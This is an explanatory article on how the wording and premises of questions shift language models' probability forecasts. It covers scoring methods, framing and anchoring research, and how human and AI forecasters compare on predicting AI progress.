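# Premise sensitivity in language models' forecasts of AI progress and risk

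## What does it mean for a forecast to depend on its premises?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate how likely future events are. People now use them to forecast when AI will reach some capability, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and whether governments will restrain it. The answers depend partly on how people ask the question. A premise is anything stated, suggested or assumed in the question, and premise sensitivity is the change in a forecast when a premise changes, whether or not the forecast should have changed.

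Consider one question in four versions.

- Plain: "What is the probability that the United States and China sign a treaty to slow down AI before 2035?"
- Negated: "What is the probability that the United States and China sign no treaty to slow down AI before 2035?"
- With a number suggested: "Is the probability of such a treaty before 2035 higher or lower than 60%? What is your estimate?"
- With an assumption added: "Suppose an AI system causes an accident in 2028 that kills a thousand people. What is the probability of such a treaty before 2035?"

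A forecaster who answers 10% to the plain question has to answer 90% to the negated one. If the 60% came from a random number generator, the forecaster should still answer 10% after reading it. Adding the accident can reasonably raise the answer, since a disaster would probably make both governments keener on a treaty. A forecaster who still answered 10% would need to explain why.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked two commercial forecasting systems about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch answered 1% and Preseen 2.2%.

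### How a language model produces a forecast

A language model takes in a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. These probabilities are enough to produce the simplest forecast. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) obtains forecasts in two ways. In one, the prompt gives the question, the date and perhaps a news item, and tells the model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10, which the researchers then rescale to run from 0 to 1. In the other, the model must answer yes or no, and the researchers use the probabilities it assigned to those words. The choice matters because a ten-step scale cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, which is a large difference for a catastrophe. The procedure that yields the forecast is called the elicitation, and it consists of the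 wording, order, answer format and method of combining answers.

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a forecast of 8% on one run and 13% on another. The noise floor is how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. If two answers given under different premises differ by less than the noise floor, that pair alone doesn't show whether the premises affected the forecast.

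More elaborate systems wrap the model in a scaffold, a program that leads it through a research process. Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (further instances of the model, each with its own task) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Such agents run a simple loop. In *TimeSeek* (2026), a test of ten models on prediction-market questions, the model chooses whether to search or predict, reads the results of any search, and repeats this until it gives a number. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also keeps a running summary of the evidence with a probability attached.

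Most systems then combine several attempts. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people who had built prize-winning bots for a forecasting tournament. The tournament organisers' template bot searches a news service, prompts the model to act as a "professional forecaster", and takes the mean or median of forecasts from several models. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) describes the system that xAI built on its Grok model, which makes eight independent forecasts with up to six searches each and reports their plain average. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) forecasts whether company mergers will go through. It instructs the model to start from historical completion rates, samples five forecasts and takes the median.

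Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) found in *AIA Forecaster* that single runs were unstable, because an agent would miss a key fact or keep using a wrong base rate (the frequency of such events in general). Their system therefore runs several agents independently and passes their reasoning to a supervisor model, which looks for disagreements and searches again to settle them. The system then applies a statistical correction because the models' probabilities are often too close to 50%, for example around 60% where 85% would be right. In *LEAP*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the model instead estimates likelihoods, or how well the evidence fits each possible outcome, and a fixed formula combines them with an explicit prior, the probability of each outcome before the evidence came in.

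Premises can enter this forecasting setup at many points. The "professional forecaster" persona and the instruction to start from historical rates are both premises. Averaging eight or ten runs cancels out much of the random scatter, but if every run uses the same loaded question, they can all err in the same direction, and averaging won't remove that error.

### Scoring and comparing probabilities

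One outcome can hardly refute a probability forecast, since an event given a 20% chance should sometimes happen. Forecasts can only be checked as a set. A forecaster is calibrated if events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration does not necessarily show skill. *U-Calibration* (2023), a theoretical paper, notes that a forecaster who gives the base rate every time has zero calibration error. If three questions in ten resolve as yes, answering "30%" to all of them is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone identify those three.

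The Brier score also measures how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the mean of (p − o)² over all forecasts, where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25, and the forecaster in the example above who always says 30% scores 0.21. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting systems, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1182 with one run per question, 0.1140 with the average of ten runs, and 0.1076 in its full form.

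If the right probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by reporting p. The second term is the average penalty for an unjustified shift. The Brier score is a poor tool for studying premise sensitivity because this penalty can be tiny even when the stated risk changes greatly. A wording that moves a forecast from a correct 1% to 5% multiplies the stated risk by five but adds only 0.0016 to the expected score, which is too little to detect in almost any realistic test.

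We can measure a shift in a forecast by the change in its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. A move from 10% to 20% changes the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, and raises the log-odds by 0.81. A move from 50% to 60% changes the odds from 1:1 to 3:2 and raises the log-odds by 0.41. The first move therefore takes twice as much evidence, though both are ten percentage points. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the same evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever the forecaster started. The log-odds of an event and its negation differ only in sign, so 10% is −2.20 and 90% is +2.20.

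By this measure, FutureSearch and Preseen disagreed about the treaty almost as much as if one had said 10% and the other 20%. Their answers were only 1.2 percentage points apart, but the gap in log-odds was 0.80. On colds, where Preseen said 8.8%, the gap was 0.25. Near the ends of the scale, rounding can turn a tiny difference into 1% versus 2%, which is a gap of 0.70, and at 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite. A large shift near either end is therefore worth checking against the raw answers.

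Alur and colleagues' correction, Platt scaling, also amplifies the effect of wording. It multiplies a forecast's log-odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73, which turns 60% into 67%. It multiplies any shift due to wording by the same factor, so a log-odds shift of 0.41 caused only by phrasing becomes about 0.70.

### Four kinds of change

An equivalent rewording changes a question's words but not the probability being forecast, so it should not change the answer. Related forecasts are coherent when they obey the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. Suppose a model gives the treaty 20%, but gives "no treaty" 70% when the question is negated. The second answer implies 30% for the treaty. The framing effect is the difference between the probabilities implied by two equivalent wordings, which here is ten percentage points, or 0.54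 in log-odds. At least one of the answers is wrong, but the pair does not show which.

Two wordings that seem equivalent may ask for different probabilities. Astral Codex Ten also put the question about colds to a human superforecaster (a person with a top record in forecasting tournaments), who answered 5% to 10% depending on an ambiguity in the wording. Halving the number of colds is a different event from halving the number of people who catch one. The problem is severe in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median estimate went from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten years by 2025, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the platform's criteria set a lower bar than many common definitions. A forecaster who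 gives a later date under a stricter definition is answering a different question, so the change is not a framing effect.

Experimenters can slip here as well. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, offered five language models choices between safe and risky options with equal average payoffs, presented as gains or as losses. In a sports scenario the models picked the riskiest play about 86% of the time in the loss version and less than 1% of the time in the gain version. But the gain version has the game tied, and the loss version has the team 15 points behind, so a good deal more than the wording differs. A coach who is 15 points down with two minutes left has every reason to gamble. (Payne's experiment concerns decisions, not forecasts, and the effect vanished when the problems appeared in purely mathematical form.)

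A forecast also shouldn't change when the prompt includes an uninformative number. A number that pulls the estimate towards it is called an anchor, and psychologists measure the strength of the pull with an anchoring index, the shift in the estimates relative to the distance between two anchors. Some numbers should change a forecast, though, because they are evidence. A probability of 60% is evidence if it comes from traders with money at stake, but not if it comes from a roll of the dice. When Alur and colleagues gave their system the current market price on the ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, its Brier score improved from 0.085 to 0.075. *TimeSeek*, by contrast, withheld market prices to prevent anchoring. A researcher who wants the model's independent forecast should hide the price, while a forecaster who only wants to be right should use it.

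A presupposition is an assumption built into a question but not stated as a condition. "When will the United States and China sign a treaty to slow down AI?" presupposes that they will sign one. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the two countries ever sign such a treaty and, if they do, a 50% chance that they sign it before 2035. The probability of a treaty before 2035 is then 10%. A forecaster who accepts the presupposition will instead put it at 50%, a shift of 2.20 in log-odds without any evidence. A sound answer would be "probably never", or a date with a statement that it applies only if a treaty is signed.

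A single verb can introduce a premise. Bet On It's *Framing Effects and Memory* recounts an experiment in which people watched a film of a traffic accident and then estimated how fast the cars were going when they "contacted", "hit" or "smashed" each other. The verb changed the estimates. The experiment tested human memory rather than forecasting, but a question about "the coming AI takeover" has the same structure. There is also no sharp line between changing a premise and merely rewording a question. *On glasses half full or half empty* explains framing effects in general as arising from both presuppositions and the inferences that listeners draw by default from a choice of words.

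A stated condition, such as the accident in 2028, asks for a conditional forecast, the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Here the answer should move if the condition is relevant, and by the right amount. If such an accident is 2.25 times as likely in futures with a treaty as in futures without one, 10% should become 20%. If it is equally likely in both, the forecast should stay put. A jump to 60% would need a ratio of 13.5, and the forecaster ought to be able to say where that comes from. (The law of total probability offers a further check, on whether the conditional answers fit the unconditional one.)

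Conditions can also be ambiguous. "Suppose a campaign for the treaty raises a billion dollars" could be about what the money would cause. Read strictly as a conditional, it also covers whatever the money would be a sign of, such as a public already alarmed about AI. The two readings can have quite different answers, so a question meant causally has to specify that reading. Astral Codex Ten observes that no rule for settling a conditional bet can express the causal claim people usually intend, but that one can ask an AI forecaster for the causal reading.

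### When the wording itself is evidence

Some serious researchers dispute the rule that equivalent rewordings should change nothing. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each entails the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, proposed a stricter standard, under which two descriptions are information equivalent only if a listener can draw no relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice between them. It need not be irrational to respond differently to descriptions that are logically equivalent but not information equivalent.

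Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that a listener never receives a fact apart from the words used to state it. The listener learns that a speaker said 'A', which is different from learning that the speaker said 'B', even when A and B are logically equivalent. Let C be a background condition relevant to the listener's judgement, and suppose speakers choosing between the two statements say 'A' more often when C holds than when it does not: P('A' | C) > P('A' | not C). By Bayes' rule, P(C | 'A') > P(C | 'B'), so a listener who ignored the choice of words would be discarding evidence about C.

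Their experiments show that speakers do behave like this, tending to mention whatever happened more often than expected. People rolled a die with black and white sides six times and then described the result. When each colour came up three times, 83% described the result by the number of blacks if black was the rarer colour on the die, against 36% if it was the more common one. Listeners can therefore learn a lot from the choice of description. A listener who starts out 50% confident that black is the rarer colour should go to about 70% on hearing "black three times out of six", and to about 21% on hearing "white three times out of six" (counting everyone who did not mention black as having mentioned white). In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one, and poured water from one to the other. Those asked for "a half-empty cup" handed over the originally full glass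 more often than those asked for "a half-full cup", so they had picked up the hint in the wording without noticing that they were being tested.

Forecasting questions can leak in the same way. An official who asks for the chance that treaty talks will *fail* may have heard something.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, add a second defence. People's preferences are often incomplete, with no fact about which option they rank higher, so choosing differently under different wordings need not make either choice a mistake. This applies only partly to forecasts. A forecaster with a vague belief, somewhere between 10% and 20%, might say 12% on one occasion and 17% on another, and neither answer is unreasonable. But the treaty will either happen or not, which gives forecasts an external standard that preferences lack. If one wording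 produces higher answers across hundreds of questions, somebody can check which wording's answers were closer to the actual outcomes.

Another defence concerns how people read numbers. In the most famous framing experiment, a disease threatens 600 lives and people choose between a sure option and a gamble. They prefer the sure option when it is described as "200 people will be saved", and the gamble when the sure option is described as "400 people will die". *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) reports an experiment with a similar problem, in which 64% of participants took the number to mean "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". Saving at least 200 people is better than losing at least 400, so the two descriptions were not equivalent for most participants. The framing effect was absent among those who read the numbers as exact.

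The explanation has not held up well as a general account. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated an earlier experiment by Mandel with about two and a half times as many people and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly" in the text. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt the explanation, because the effect appears in gambles over money, where the "at least" reading is implausible. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that spelling out the missing half of the sure option ("200 people saved and 400 people not saved") radically alters the effect, so incomplete descriptions do seem to matter. Forecasting questions should avoid ambiguity about numbers, which is easy to do by writing "kills at least a thousand people" instead of "kills a thousand people".

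Leakage excuses a forecaster whose answer moves with the wording only if the asker chose the words, people who know different things tend to choose them differently, and what they know bears on the event. The shift must also be of a sensible size, because a stranger's phrasing is weak evidence compared with 212 sources. Human listeners seem to grasp some of this. In six experiments with 1,211 people, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025, *From preference shifts to information leaks*) found that the framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker and listener were competitors and the hint therefore deserved less trust. Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the frame reduced the effect only occasionally.

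McKenzie and colleagues grant that random assignment makes a frame uninformative. But a model that sees only one version, and is not told that it was chosen at random, may still treat the phrasing as a clue, and may be right to, given what it knows. An experiment that does not disclose the randomisation can therefore measure a framing effect without establishing that the model reasoned badly. Telling the model that the wording was chosen at random, or showing it both wordings in one prompt, removes this justification for relying on the phrasing.

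Even an excusable shift in a forecast can mislead the person who asked for it. For example, an analyst who expects AGI soon might ask a model "when will AGI arrive?" The model treats the phrasing as evidence that arrival is likely and gives a confident date. That may be a fair inference from an informed speaker's wording, but this part of the answer only reflects the analyst's own expectation. The analyst learns nothing from it and may well count it as independent support.

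## How accurate are language models' forecasts, and do they hold up on AI?

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as professional human forecasters. The clearest evidence comes from FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which Metaculus puts the same questions to bots and people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20.03 points, a gap that would be very unlikely between equally good teams (p = 0.00001).

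The points measure how much more probability one team gave to what happened than the other did. On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the bots' probability for the actual outcome by the professionals', takes the natural logarithm and multiplies it by 100. If the bots put 50% on the actual outcome, the professionals would lead by 20 points with 61% and by 0.26 points with 50.13%. Confident mistakes lose many points. A team that gives 1% to something that then happens, when the other team gave it 10%, loses 230 points on that question.

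The bots have abruptly closed most of their gap with the human team. They trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.03 points in the four seasons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 points in spring 2026, according to Metaculus. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37, so it doesn't prove that the teams are now equal. The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring, although luck plays a large part in individual rankings.

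Results on ForecastBench are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and those from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. The benchmark's dataset questions come from templates applied to series such as share prices and economic statistics, and its market questions come from prediction platforms. AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. Cassi's system then became the first to rank above them on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

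In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison because the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the two-year gap, which it admits becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The objection is sound despite Good Judgment's commercial interest, but it doesn't apply to FutureEval, where the professionals answer new questions every season. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh and cited the professionals' wins there "by a large margin", but that margin has since disappeared.

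A more serious objection is that bots may copy the market. Forecasts by GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but wrote in one of its rationales that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A system that follows the market will be accurate only where the market is. Copying doesn't explain the FutureEval result as easily, because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

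These results cover forecasting in general, and AI is one of 17 subjects in FutureEval. A typical question about the AI industry was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March 2026. Models could reach parity across all subjects combined and still be weak in any one of them.

### People's forecasts of AI progress

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a later post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander (2026) describes AI as an anomaly, a field where forecasting techniques that work everywhere else seem to fail. Most of the evidence for this is about human forecasters.

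Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress that had cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated growth in computing power and publication counts. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 resolved questions from a large tournament on existential risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models did much better than participants had expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than other participants did.

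The most recent review of forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), compares Benjamin Todd's own forecasts and other people's with 18 months of results. Todd writes about AI and sat on one of the institute's forecasting panels. The largest miss was on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was bolder than most of the panel's forecasts. The actual score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

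Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a more favourable view of human forecasting. It scored forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey by AI Digest, a publication about AI. The table compares some of their median answers with the figures Todd reports. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

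| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
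| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath a year ahead. Todd, forecasting some months later about a date a year further off, gave a lower number than they had. So at least some people could see this progress coming. They were an unusual group, though. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and people with such views could be right about fast progress without being good forecasters. (Within the survey, respondents who expected such machines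 later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.)

Even this group put revenue at about half its true level, and a premise in the survey may have contributed. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, which was already out of date; the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Many respondents explained that they had multiplied the current figure by two or three, so the error carried over into their forecasts. But Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, and the respondents' assumed growth rate contributed more to the error than the outdated figure did.

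People have mostly been too cautious about what AI systems can do and how much money they earn, but their record on everything else is less consistent. The survey's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But overall AI progress has been only 70% to 90% as fast as in that scenario.

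### Models' forecasts of AI progress

In one well-known miss, Alexander reports, top human and AI superforecasters gave a 5% chance in summer 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

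That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible. A single miss can't show that 5% was unreasonable, but it counts in favour of anybody who gave a higher figure. The result raises the credibility of a forecaster who said 25% by a factor of five relative to one who said 5%. Very few people may have given a higher figure. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, and Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. The probability also depends on the exact question. Formal validation of OpenAI's solution could take several years, so a forecaster could sensibly have given a far lower probability to a prize being awarded in 2026 than to a solution in 2026.

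Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They built CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances between January 2024 and March 2026. Of the papers reporting these advances, 1,141 were about AI. For each advance, a model might have to say whether it would happen by a certain date, choose the method that would succeed from four options, propose a method itself, or name the month in which the result would appear. They put these questions to six models and scored each model on advances that came after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends.

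The models were good at recognising the method. GPT-5.4, the best of them, chose correctly 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They were bad at judging whether an advance would happen. None got more than 53% right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The questions were hard because Wu and colleagues paired real findings with altered versions that had not come true. The versions in one pair differed on whether a drug mechanism made opioids more effective in mice. GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the true version and "yes" to the false one.

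Every model tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months for LLaMA 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. GPT-5.4's median error was six and a half months. Wu and colleagues conclude that models systematically expect science to move more slowly than it does. But some of this lateness would come from how they selected events, because the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Suppose a model correctly judges in January 2025 that an advance is equally likely to come in any month of the next three years. Its best single guess is the middle of 2026. The test would exclude every such advance that came later than this guess. Those that came by March 2026 would have come in August 2025 on average, so the model would look about ten months late even though it had no bias.

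The differences between models are harder to dismiss. LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-4o dated the same events and had training cutoffs only two months apart, but LLaMA 3.3's dates averaged July 2025 and GPT-4o's averaged February 2028. The true dates averaged February 2025.

In CUSP, models dated AI advances more accurately than advances in biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. CUSP scores a date as e^(−0.1d), where d is the error in months, so an exact answer earns 1. The models averaged 0.48 on AI, equivalent to being about seven months out every time, and between 0.20 and 0.29 in the other four fields. They were near chance in every field at predicting whether an advance would happen at all. In a comparison on 100 AI-related events, human participants with the same evidence as GPT-4o got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5%. Memory may explain part of the human advantage,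 because participants answered after many of the events had happened, although they had to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model, and even GPT-5.4 is no longer near the frontier.

Wu and colleagues also told the models that the best score on a version of the OSWorld benchmark was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is only one question, but the models had been given the current score, so not knowing it can't explain their error.

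Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested newer models on a narrower task. They had AI models propose 288 changes to working solutions from eight machine learning competitions, such as adding a second model and averaging its predictions with those of the first. They then tested each change to measure its effect on the score. Five models saw the code and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. It predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13 and was right about the direction 69% of the time.

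Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimate large changes, but their numbers don't show that the models share the caution people have shown about AI. They plotted predicted changes against actual ones and fitted a line, whose slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61. An idea that improved the score by two units got a prediction of about 1.2. A forecaster who can foresee only part of a result should make predictions less extreme than the results. If the predictions are right on average, so that ideas with a predicted gain of one unit do gain one unit on average, the slope of this line equals R². For Opus 5.5 that would be a slope of 0.49, which is less steep than the actual 0.61.

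For someone who receives a prediction, it is more useful to know how large a gain to expect when the model predicts a gain of one unit. Dividing R² by the slope gives this expected gain, which is 0.80 units for Opus 5.5 and between 0.62 and 0.72 for the other four. The models' predictions in these experiments were therefore somewhat too extreme.

### Why forecasts of AI might run low

Forecasters may be using base rates from slower years. Todd explains that in early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. He often forecast halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. AI forecasters are at least as exposed to this problem as Todd was. De Neufville (2026), a professional forecaster who works with Preseen, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that their great advantage is being able to ground almost every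 part of a forecast in historical base rates. In a field that is speeding up, those rates will be too low.

Some bots also receive this assumption as an instruction. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus writes that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is sensible for most questions about the next three months, but it could lower a forecast of next year's FrontierMath score. Anyone with a set of resolved AI questions could check by running a model on them with and without that sentence in the prompt.

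Outdated knowledge is another possible explanation. A model without web access has no information about events after its training cutoff, which in AI can mean missing several generations of systems. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) measured the effect of this gap. It gave models an AI system's name, some public facts about it and a few sample questions from a benchmark, then asked them to predict the share of the benchmark the system would get right. For systems released before their cutoffs, three leading models ranked 77% to 80% of pairs of systems correctly, compared with 64% for always ranking the newer system higher. Nearly all of this knowledge came from the system's name.

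The advantage shrinks on systems released after a model's training cutoff. GPT-4.1, whose training data ends in June 2024, beat the ranking by release date by 21 percentage points on earlier systems but fell 4 points behind it on later ones. Claude Opus 5.5 still led by 8 points on systems newer than its cutoff, but its lead was only 2 points on eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, which could be chance. Shan and colleagues tested estimates of existing systems' scores rather than forecasts of progress, so their results concern what a model knows before it starts to forecast. Web search should supply much of the missing knowledge if the model looks up the current state of AI instead of relying on its training data. It would not have helped with the OSWorld question, where the prompt supplied the current score.

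Todd also blames himself for not fully appreciating that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the first rise is 0.71 and the second is 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. If progress is steady in log-odds, somebody who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in a year and expects two more points the next year will predict too low a score. None of the tests above establishes that language models make this mistake.

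A natural way to extrapolate AI progress is to relate the computing power used to train systems to the length of task they can handle, then project forward. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record on 62 AI systems and found both figures for only seven. Developers of closed models mostly don't publish how much computing power they used, and METR's time horizons did not cover any of the open models in the sample.

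Revisions to benchmarks can also distort trends. Seven systems have scores on both the old and new versions of METR's time-horizon test. Costa finds that when one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from so few systems, but a forecaster who combines old and new scores without adjustment could mistake part of the revision's effect for faster progress. The evidence is also narrow, because 73% of the quantitative results in the audit came from METR. If METR's tasks do not represent AI ability in general, forecasts that rely on them will be skewed too.

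This dependence supports a more sceptical view of the whole pattern. Alexander reports that some experts don't think there is a problem with AI forecasting at all. A few bad years are compatible with good forecasting if the misses have a common cause. If someone gives median estimates for ten independent measures of AI progress, the chance that all ten come out above the median is 1 in 1,024. If all ten depend on whether the faster trend after 2024 continues, the chance is 1 in 2. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and company revenue are not independent, because better models raise them all.

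Each forecasting round should count as roughly one observation. Human forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in three rounds: the Metaculus tournament, the existential risk tournament and the panel that Todd joined. If forecasts in each round were equally likely to be too high or too low, all three rounds would be too low one time in eight. The AI Digest survey was close on some benchmarks, too low on others and too high on one. These results suggest that generalist forecasters have been too slow to update on AI capabilities, but the evidence is considerably weaker than a list of a dozen misses makes it seem.

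The case is even weaker for language models. It rests on one famous 5% forecast, one question about OSWorld, and a set of late dates that are partly explained by the choice of events. The models that gave those dates are also well behind the systems that match professionals in tournaments. A user who raises every AI forecast from a model to correct for its supposed caution is basing the correction mostly on human errors. The correction would also need to be limited to forecasts of capabilities, because this record contains no evidence that forecasts of AI catastrophes are too low, and the survey's respondents overestimated how worried the public would become.

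### From next quarter to the next few decades

The questions that matter most to AI policy are about events years or decades away, and the tournaments can't test forecasts of those. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved between January and May 2026. The ForecastBench questions resolved so far lean towards short-range topics with plenty of data, while those that need longer-range judgement are still pending, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) describes even excellent human forecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

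When an event is rare, waiting to see whether it happens usually helps very little in judging which forecast was better. Suppose one model gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 and another gives 5%. If 2036 arrives without a catastrophe, the first model will have given that outcome 99% and the second 95%. That is a ratio of only 1.04 in favor of the first model, so ten years of waiting would produce almost no evidence about which to trust. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence is much stronger, at five to one in favor of the second model, but it comes too late to be useful. Scoring forecasts of many separate risks together would help in principle, but there is no large collection of cases similar to AI catastrophes to score.

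The Forecasting Research Institute used its tournament on existential risk to examine whether people with good short-range records hold different views about long-range risk. Such a comparison could show which views go along with short-range skill, but not whether those views are correct, because the skill may not carry over to long-range forecasts.

There are reasons to expect that much of this accuracy won't carry over to long-range forecasts about AI. A bot asked whether a share price will move by a certain amount next month can look up how often such prices have moved that far in a month. No comparable frequency exists for a transition to machines that outperform people at everything. Giving extra weight to the status quo helps over three months, when most things stay as they are, but much less over thirty years. Errors in a growth rate also compound. A forecaster who expects AI revenue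 to triple in a year when it actually grows 4.8-fold is off by a factor of 1.6. If both rates were to continue for five years, the factor would be about 10.

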